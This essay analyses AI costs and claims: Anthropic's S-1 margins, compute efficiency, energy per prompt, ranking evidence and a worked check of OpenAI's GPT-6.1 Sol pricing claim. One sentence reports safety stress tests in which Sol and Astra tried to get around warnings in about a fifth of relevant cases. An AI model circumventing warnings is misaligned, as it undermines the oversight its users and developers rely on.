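The largest expense excluded from cost of revenue is research and development, which includes training. Software companies normally exclude it too, but they can often sell the same product for years. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) points out that models released in the six months to September accounted for over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic stopped developing new models, much of that revenue might soon disappear. To show how sensitive the margin is to this exclusion, OnlyCFO adds half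 of research and development to the cost of revenue, a share it calls arbitrary.

| Costs subtracted from revenue, first half of 2026 | Revenue left |
|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 85% |
| Cost of revenue and the highest estimate for free use | 81% |
| Cost of revenue and all sales and marketing, including partner fees | 66% |
| Cost of revenue and half of research and development | 56% |
| All compute and infrastructure, whatever its use | 45% |

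The 85% compares only what customers pay with what it costs to run the model for them. Customers clearly pay more than that cost, even after partner fees. But the figure does not mean that Anthropic is highly profitable, since the company made an operating loss of $693 million in that half-year.

The figure also depends on how Anthropic splits its compute bill between serving, training and research, which it doesn't disclose. The company manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If a group of chips serves customers by day and runs experiments at night, Anthropic could divide the cost by hours used, or it could count the whole cost as serving because it needs that many chips at the busiest time of day. If it moved a tenth of its compute bill from research to serving, the cost of revenue would rise to $3.28 billion and the margin would fall to 80%. That wouldn't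 change the conclusion for 2026, but the same shift in the first half of 2025 would have turned a 12% margin into a loss.

### Why revenue per compute dollar is hard to interpret

Anthropic also reports its revenue per dollar of compute spending, which it calls compute efficiency. This rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The last value is based on $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute spending (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

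The name suggests a technical improvement, but the ratio combines four things:

revenue per compute dollar = p × q × s / c

- p is the average price of a million tokens.
- q is the number of tokens, in millions, that a chip set aside for customers produces in an hour, including any time it sits idle.
- s is the share of all chip-hours set aside for paying customers.
- c is the cost of a chip-hour.

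Suppose a developer charges $5 per million tokens, each serving chip produces a million tokens an hour, a quarter of the chips serve customers and a chip-hour costs $2. The ratio is 5 × 1 × 0.25 / 2, or about 0.63. Several quite different changes would double it:

| Change | New ratio |
|---|---|
| Better software doubles the tokens a busy chip produces | 1.25 |
| New customers fill chips that were idle half the time | 1.25 |
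| Customers switch to a model that costs twice as much but is no harder to run | 1.25 |
| The developer moves chips from research and doubles the share serving customers | 1.25 |

Only the first is an improvement in the technology, and the second would reverse if customers left.

The accounts make some explanations for the rise in Anthropic's ratio less likely. The share of compute spent on paying customers apparently fell between the two half-years, so Anthropic didn't raise the ratio by moving chips out of research. Higher list prices don't explain it either, because the price of Anthropic's main Opus model fell by two-thirds in November 2025. The remaining explanations are better efficiency, fuller use of the chips, cheaper chip-hours and a change in which models customers buy. The public figures aren't enough to tell these apart.

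Demand must have played a large part in the rise in Anthropic's revenue per compute dollar, which tripled in half a year from about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025. Over those two quarters, revenue rose from about $2.1 billion to $11.6 billion, while compute spending rose from about $3 billion to $5.6 billion. Anthropic says it had bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that its compute base did not change with demand during the period. But it also says that demand always exceeded the available compute, which makes it less likely that many chips had been idle. A good part of the gain could therefore be real efficiency, though outsiders can't tell how much.

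The shortage is another reason for caution about the margin. A company has little need to lower its prices when customers want more than it can supply. If supply catches up, competition could push prices down even if serving costs stay the same.

### The third quarter and the case for rising costs

Anthropic reported its third-quarter results on 2 November. Revenue was $16.96 billion, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026). Revenue per dollar of this spending was therefore about $1.71, down 18% from the second quarter.

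Claude probably hadn't become less efficient. Anthropic had bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It doesn't say how much more. If the premium was 50%, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the total bill would have been $8.2 billion. The ratio would then have been 2.06, almost the same as in the second quarter. A moderate premium could explain nearly the whole decline if Anthropic had bought little short-term compute before. Because the ratio also depends on compute prices, its earlier rise doesn't prove that the technology improved.

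People who expect costs to rise with scale can point to Anthropic's spending commitments. The company has signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and expects about half to fall due before the end of 2030. It owes many of these payments whether or not it uses the chips. Before the November update, Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has said that a company in this position could go bankrupt if it planned for demand to grow tenfold in a year and demand grew only fivefold.

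The main danger is that chips sit idle. If a developer rents enough chips to serve 100 million tasks and customers want only 60 million, each task costs about 1.67 times as much as planned (1 / 0.6), even though the model and chips work as expected.

There are reasonable answers to this. New long-term capacity can replace expensive short-term capacity, which would lower the average cost of a chip-hour. Anthropic can use spare chips for research, and it can cancel its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027. Its adjusted operating income, which excludes items such as the $2 billion in charges for its donation programme, also rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion in the third quarter. But the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, and the company expects to use even more short-term compute soon.

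Total spending will almost certainly rise, but the cost of serving a single task could still fall, because it depends on how well the chips are used and how much each contract costs.

Anthropic states that it cut the cost per task to customers by about 40% for Opus 5.5 and about 25% for Fable 5.1 "while preserving our margins". If the percentage margin on Opus 5.5 stayed the same, Anthropic's own cost per task must also have fallen by about 40%. Both models came out in September, so the company's third-quarter results are of little use for checking this. A stable ratio of cost of revenue to revenue in the fourth quarter would support the claim, although the accounts don't give margins for individual models.

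### OpenAI's accounts and the growth in compute spending

OpenAI has not published a comparable filing. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified his report. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, lists OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion.

Total costs per dollar of revenue allow a rough comparison with Anthropic, whose nine-month figures appear in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

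| Company and period | Revenue | Total operating costs | Costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $34 billion | $2.60 |
| Anthropic, January–September 2025 | $2.55 billion | $7.77 billion | $3.05 |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $34.50 billion | $1.04 |

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than OpenAI for each dollar it earned. Comparing OpenAI's 2025 accounts with Anthropic's 2026 accounts makes OpenAI look far less efficient, but OpenAI's costs may have changed as much as Anthropic's since 2025. No equivalent OpenAI accounts for 2026 are public.

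These totals also include research, so they don't give the cost of serving ChatGPT. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI has also had to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, so some of the money Microsoft received may not have paid for chips.

Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's filing supports the estimate for Anthropic. Its compute spending rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and 4.8-fold between the third quarters of the two years. Compute itself probably grew less than 4.8-fold, because Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity. If that premium was 50%, as assumed above, spending at long-term prices would have grown about fourfold.

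### Hosting prices and chip speeds as independent checks

Outsiders can estimate serving costs without a developer's help by looking at what competing hosts charge to run open-weight models. These hosts don't have to recover the cost of training the models. If several of them charge about the same low price for months, that price is probably a ceiling on what an efficient company has to spend to serve the model.

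A host may sell at a loss to attract customers, which would make serving look cheaper than it is. It may also store the model's parameters at lower precision, which saves money but can make the answers worse. But a small host often has too few customers to keep its chips fully used, so a large developer could serve the same model for less.

The other method starts from how fast the chips work:

cost per million tokens = cost of the server per hour / (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

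DeepSeek reported in March 2025 that, over one day, its eight-chip H800 servers for generating text produced an average of about 14,800 tokens a second each. At $2 per chip-hour, a server costs $16 an hour and produces 53 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost $0.30. At the time, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1.

That leaves out the servers that read customers' input. DeepSeek calculated that all its servers together cost $87,072 a day and would have brought in $562,027 a day if it had billed every token at R1's prices. Costs would then be 15% of revenue, about the same as for Anthropic. But DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower, because it offered free use and night-time discounts and charged less for V3.

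Without measurements like these, analysts have to model a chip's speed from its specifications, as Epoch AI's inference index does. In one test, the hardware reached only about half the speed the index predicted. Halving the speed doubles the cost per token, so an estimate of $0.30 would become $0.60. Such models are more useful for comparing chips, where some of the error may cancel out, than for estimating a developer's margin.

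The number of simultaneous customers affects cost even more. In the test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash described earlier, four AMD accelerators produced about 1,300 tokens a second for 64 requests at once, or about 20 for each request. If only one customer were using the system and got answers twice as fast, the chips would produce about 40 tokens a second, and each token would cost about 32 times as much.

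These figures also provide a check on whether Anthropic's margin is believable. Its cost of revenue was 14.6% of revenue, or $3.65 per million output tokens if applied to a model priced at $25, as Opus 4.5 was. That is about 12 times DeepSeek's $0.30. If costs rise in proportion to active parameters, $3.65 would cover a model with about 450 billion active parameters, running on DeepSeek's older chips at DeepSeek's level of efficiency. V4-Pro, one of the largest open models, has 49 billion active parameters. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Opus, and the calculation assumes the same margin on every type of token, but the comparison gives no reason to think the reported serving costs are impossibly low.

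### Energy per prompt

Developers have published even less about energy than about money. In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in a minute and a half. It gave this breakdown:

| Part of the system | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Machines kept ready but idle | 0.02 |
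| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 |

Google's count covers more than many outside estimates, which include only the busy AI chips. The main criticism is that Google gave the median and not the average. Suppose 90% of prompts use 0.24 watt-hours and the other 10% are long requests that use 10. The median is 0.24, but the average is 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 1.2, about five times as much. Outsiders would need the average and the number of prompts to work out Google's total consumption, and Google published neither. The figure also excludes training and image and video generation. Other critics focused on Google's water figure, which leaves out the water that power stations use.

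Google also reported that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. It credited changes to its models with a factor of 23 and fuller use of its machines with 1.4, which together account for nearly all of the drop. A 23-fold gain is possible if a company replaces a large model with a small one that uses a few percent as many parameters for each token. But the median prompt may also have changed. If people began to send shorter questions, or Google sent more of them to its smallest model, the median would fall without any model becoming more efficient. To check the claim, outsiders would need to know how much energy the old and new systems used on the same prompts.

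Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. He gave no method and didn't say which models or kinds of query he included. The number is plausible for a short question. In February 2025, Epoch AI had estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical GPT-4o query and about 2.5 watt-hours for one with 10,000 tokens of input.

Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per prompt is much less plausible as an average for everything OpenAI does for customers. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At 0.34 watt-hours each, they would need 850 megawatt-hours a day, an average of 35 megawatts. OpenAI's data centres had 1,900 megawatts of capacity at the end of that year. Even if they had only half as much when Altman wrote, ordinary prompts would account for less than 4% of it. Yet about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served customers. Data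 centres don't always run at full power, but that can't explain a gap that large. Much of the energy must go to work that his figure doesn't represent well, such as long reasoning, coding agents, images and requests from other companies' software.

Independent researchers can measure open models directly. In May 2025, MIT Technology Review published energy estimates for two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, doubling the energy measured at the chips to allow for cooling and other equipment. The model with 8 billion parameters used about 114 joules (0.03 watt-hours) per response, and the one with 405 billion used about 6,700 joules (1.9 watt-hours). Google's and Altman's figures both fall between these, so they are physically plausible, but the almost 60-fold range is too wide to confirm either.

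Electricity is a small part of the cost of an answer. In 2025, OpenAI's data centres had about 1,100 watts of capacity for each H100-equivalent. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs 11 cents an hour, while renting the chip costs about $2 an hour. Energy figures are more useful for estimating how long the chips work. At 1,100 watts, the 0.24 watt-hours used by Google's median prompt corresponds to about 0.8 seconds on one H100-equivalent, which would cost about $0.0004 to rent. Google uses its own chips and has different costs, so its real figure will differ. On this estimate, a thousand median prompts cost well under a dollar to serve, and a coding agent that works for an hour could easily cost more than that.

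## Ranking the evidence and testing a new claim

Chip-hours, test scores, company accounts and executives' remarks are all evidence about scaling and cost, but some deserve much more trust than others. That trust should depend mostly on whether an outsider can repeat the measurement and how much a false statement would hurt whoever made it.

### How the sources rank

| Source | Can outsiders repeat the measurement? | What a false statement costs |
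|---|---|---|
| Open weights and code | Yes, for size, speed and scores | Quick public exposure |
| Independent tests | Yes, with access and money | The tester's reputation, on which its business depends |
| Audited accounts and securities filings | No | Lawsuits, fines, possible prosecution |
| Documents owed to regulators | No, and the public rarely sees them | Fines |
| System cards (safety reports on new models) | Scores often, training details no | Reputation, and fines for some safety claims |
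| Blog posts and launch pages | Sometimes | Reputation, and penalties for deceptive advertising |
| Interviews | Rarely | Usually little |
| Leaks | No | Little for an anonymous source, more for the publisher |

The ranking is only a starting point, because a source can be excellent on one question and useless on another. Anyone can count DeepSeek-V3's parameters from the released files, but those files don't show how many hours the model took to train. Anthropic's accounts are strong evidence of its total spending on compute but weaker evidence of what it spends on serving customers, because the company decides how to divide that total among different uses.

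Low-ranked sources are sometimes right. The anonymous employees who called Orion a small step in 2024 were right about OpenAI's pretraining, but outsiders had no good way to know that until OpenAI published its loss figures two years later.

### Statements against the speaker's interest

A developer will praise its new model whether the model is much better or only slightly better, so the praise is weak evidence. An admission is stronger, because people seldom volunteer bad news about their own company unless it is true. Bayes' rule expresses the difference in numbers:

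odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true / chance of the statement if false)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has made a major advance. If the company would announce an advance 90% of the time when it had made one and 60% of the time when it hadn't, an announcement raises that probability to 60%. Suppose the outsider also thinks there is a 50% chance that the company's progress is slow. If the company would admit this 20% of the time when it was true and 2% of the time when it wasn't, an admission raises that probability to 91%.

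Pachocki's remark about two "surprisingly slow" years was an admission of this kind. But he also promised large gains, and candour about the past can make a promise more persuasive. Most speakers have several interests, so it helps to ask which one a statement goes against.

### What the law requires

Anthropic's registration statement carries the most legal risk of any document that has informed the public about AI costs. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

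Investors who bought shares issued under the statement can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and usually without proving that they relied on the false passage. If an investor paid the offer price of $100 and sold at $70 before suing, the company could owe up to $30 a share, minus any part of the fall that it proves had another cause. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use this defense. An auditor is liable under this section only for the figures it certified, so Anthropic carries this liability for the unaudited 2026 figures and the auditor doesn't.

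The standard is lower for a company's later statements, such as quarterly results announcements. Under the general rule against securities fraud, investors must show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. That rule also covers private fundraising, but the public rarely sees what a private company tells its investors. Altman ruled out a public offering in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, so OpenAI has no comparable document.

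Launch pages are subject to advertising law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and it expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims. This should discourage a company from inventing a price comparison, but the company can still use vague words like "near" and "typical".

Article 53 and Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act require developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used for training, the training time, and the model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the compute if they don't know it. These are the figures that outsiders most want, but they go to regulators.

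| Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Training compute, training time, energy consumption, design and size |
| Businesses that build products on the model | Design and number of parameters, but not compute or energy |
| The public | A summary of the training data |

Regulators have to protect trade secrets in the documents they receive. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times that much in 2024. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the threshold. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, so the public can learn that a model probably passed the threshold, though not by how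 much. It can fine a developer for violations, including supplying false information, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these duties covers the price of a task or the cost of serving it.

### Transparency scores and outside auditors

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found companies especially closed about training compute, and ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy use, carbon emissions or water. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so a company can disclose far more than most do. The index records whether a company has disclosed something but doesn't verify it, so DeepSeek's hours for V3 would count as disclosure even if they were inaccurate.

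In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The pledges and the accord both concern safety, and nothing in the public accounts of them extends the scrutiny to prices, training costs or the returns on compute.

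Evaluators with inside access could still check some claims about scaling, as METR did at Anthropic when it examined whether faster growth in compute explained the company's progress. Outsiders can't repeat that analysis without the evidence that Anthropic removed. An auditor's conclusion is stronger evidence than the company's own word, but the public still has to take it on trust.

### A procedure for checking a claim

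1. Copy the claim exactly as the developer worded it, including the unit.
2. List what it leaves out, such as failed attempts, research or token use.
3. Find the baseline, which is usually an older model, a rival or a past price.
4. Redo the arithmetic from published figures.
5. Look for a measurement by someone who did not make the claim.
6. Work out who gains if people believe it.
7. Give each version of the claim a probability, and note what evidence would change it.

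OpenAI's claim about GPT-6.1 Sol is a good test of this procedure because the prices are public, an independent company has tested the model, and many people changed the claim's wording when they repeated it.

### What OpenAI claimed about GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, published on 29 September 2026, has the headline "Near-Astra intelligence for a fifth of the price". The text below it makes the more precise claim that Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra on coding by agents, computer use and professional work, at one-fifth of Astra's standard prices for input and output tokens.

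That claim is about the price per token and covers only three kinds of work. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* put "one fifth the cost" in its headline, which could mean the price of a finished task or what OpenAI pays to run the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* added scientific research to the kinds of work on which Sol comes close to Astra.

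The claim leaves out how many tokens each model uses, which effort setting the customer chooses, and how close "near" is. It also omits a safety gap. According to Digital Trends, Sol failed 4.3% of OpenAI's computer-use stress tests and Astra failed 2.4%. Sol also tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of the relevant tests, compared with 17.4% for Astra. A customer who has to supervise the cheaper model more closely saves less.

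Astra is a fair baseline because it was the best model OpenAI then sold, but it was expensive. Its token prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so one-fifth of Astra's price is half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI had also been selling GPT-6 Sol for a week at the same standard prices as the new model. Info Data's *OpenAI ha presentato GPT‑6.1 Sol. Ecco cosa dobbiamo sapere, in cinque punti* (2026) argues that GPT-6 Sol is the right comparison. Against that baseline, the new model offered better performance and cheaper cached input, but no cut in headline prices.

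### Prices and token counts

| Price per million tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sol as a share of Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $10 | $2 | 20% |
| Cached input | $1 | $0.10 | 10% |
| Output | $50 | $10 | 20% |

The claim about prices is therefore correct, and for cached input it is too modest. The cost of a task also depends on token use:

Sol's cost / Astra's cost = r × (0.2 − 0.1 × c)

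- r is the number of tokens Sol uses on a task, divided by the number Astra uses.
- c is the share of Astra's bill that pays for cached input.

This assumes that Sol's use of every kind of token is higher by the same factor, and that storing text in the cache also costs a fifth as much.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gives a direct measurement. With both models at maximum effort, the average task in its Intelligence Index cost $0.72 with Sol and $3.26 with Astra. That is 22%, slightly more than a fifth, and the formula shows how many extra tokens would explain it:

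| Share of Astra's bill for cached input | Cost if Sol used the same tokens | Extra tokens needed to reach 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 17% | 30% |
| 60% | 14% | 58% |

A test run on an earlier version of the index gives a rough idea of cached input's share of the cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists 42 million output tokens and a total cost of $3,013 for that run. At $50 per million tokens, output cost $2,100, or 70% of the total, which leaves at most 30% for cached input.

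Cached input probably makes up a larger share of the cost on the newer index, which added long office tasks for agents. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol, even though it wrote 10% to 30% more output and the only price change was a halving of the price of cached input. That change could save at most half of what GPT-6 Sol spent on cached input, so cached input must have made up more than 60% of its bill, unless the new model also took in less text. Sol therefore probably uses between 10% and 60% more tokens than Astra. Artificial Analysis's model pages chart cost by token type, so a buyer who needs a firmer number can replace the assumed share with a measured one.

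Mixing versions of the index would invalidate the comparison. Astra cost $1.67 per task on the earlier version and $3.26 on the newer one, even though its token prices hadn't changed. Someone who divided Sol's $0.72 by the older figure would get 43% and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had exaggerated.

### Independent scores

Sol scored one point below Astra on the Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Sol had been five points below, so OpenAI had closed most of the gap in a week. The results on other tests vary more:

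| Test | Who ran it | Sol's score compared with Astra's | Sol's cost per task as a share of Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Independent tester | 1 point lower | 22% |
| Coding Agent Index, Sol at its second-highest effort | Independent tester | 1 point higher | Under 15% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | OpenAI | Equal | About 20% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | OpenAI | 2.1 points lower | About 14% |
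| Terminal-Bench Science | OpenAI | Lower | 23% |

Several news reports carry OpenAI's DeepSWE result, including Business Today, Digital Trends and Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI is the source for all of them, so together they count as one piece of evidence. Info Data warns that OpenAI's tests used different settings and can't replace independent tests.

The effort setting can greatly change the apparent saving. Artificial Analysis' *All Releases* lists Astra at $0.82 per task at low effort, only 14% more than Sol at maximum effort. At maximum effort, Astra scored 53 and Sol 52, so Astra at low effort would be worth its higher price only if it lost less than a point at a quarter of its maximum-effort cost, which is unlikely. On the coding index, Sol scored three points lower at maximum effort than at the setting below it, so paying for the most reasoning doesn't always help.

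A small gap in scores can matter if failures are expensive. Suppose the one-point difference means Sol fails one more task in every hundred. Sol saves $2.54 per task, or $254 over a hundred tasks, so it is the better buy unless that extra failure costs more than $254. A customer drafting routine reports would choose Sol, but one changing a payment system might not.

### OpenAI's interests and the confidence each version deserves

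OpenAI had good reasons to publicise a cheap, capable model that week. Hindustan Times notes that the launch came one day after OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. Info Data suggests that OpenAI also had a broader commercial motive, to make it affordable for customers to give agents more of their work.

The claim is also partly against OpenAI's interest, because it gives Astra's customers a reason to switch to a model at one-fifth the price. That makes the claim a little more believable, though OpenAI could gain overall if Sol is much cheaper to run or attracts many new users. Artificial Analysis has no obvious stake in which of two OpenAI models offers better value.

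The headline uses the wrong unit by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* argues that customers should choose a model by the economics of the full task. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that buyers want "the price per task". In this case, the headline's measure and the price per task give almost the same result.

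The percentages below are rough judgments, but writing them down makes it possible to see later whether they were too high.

| Version of the claim | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard token prices are a fifth of Astra's | Over 99% | Published price lists |
| Sol comes close to Astra across a broad mix of tests | 90% | One-point gap in an independent test |
| A typical task costs 15% to 25% as much | 85% | Independent and company results mostly agree |
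| Sol comes close to Astra in scientific research | Under 50% | OpenAI's precise wording leaves science out |
| Sol costs OpenAI a fifth as much to run | No useful estimate | No public data on serving costs |

Results from a second independent tester could raise or lower the middle three. A business can also run both models on a few hundred of its own tasks, which would be better evidence for that business than any index.

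The claim soon became outdated as buying advice. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output and left Sol's standard prices unchanged, so Sol's prices are now a quarter of Astra's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the new Sol level with the original Astra, at about 15% of the original Astra's cost per task, but the new Astra is five points ahead of the old one. If "Astra" means the current model, a customer who still expects near-Astra performance for a fifth of the price would be wrong about both the performance and the price.

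### Where the public evidence runs out

Public data can't show whether OpenAI found a cheaper way to run a strong model or accepted a smaller profit on it, because the prices could be the same in both cases. If Astra's margin is 85%, a million output tokens cost OpenAI $7.50 to produce. At the same margin, a million Sol output tokens cost $1.50, a fifth as much. But if Sol's margin is only 50%, they cost $5, two-thirds as much as Astra's.

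OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes improvements to the company's models and to the software that runs them, so real savings are plausible. But it concerns an earlier family of models, and some of the same improvements could also make Astra cheaper to run. OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's active parameters or training compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of Sol's progress came from extra training, better methods or learning from Astra's output. The claim therefore provides no evidence about the returns to scaling.
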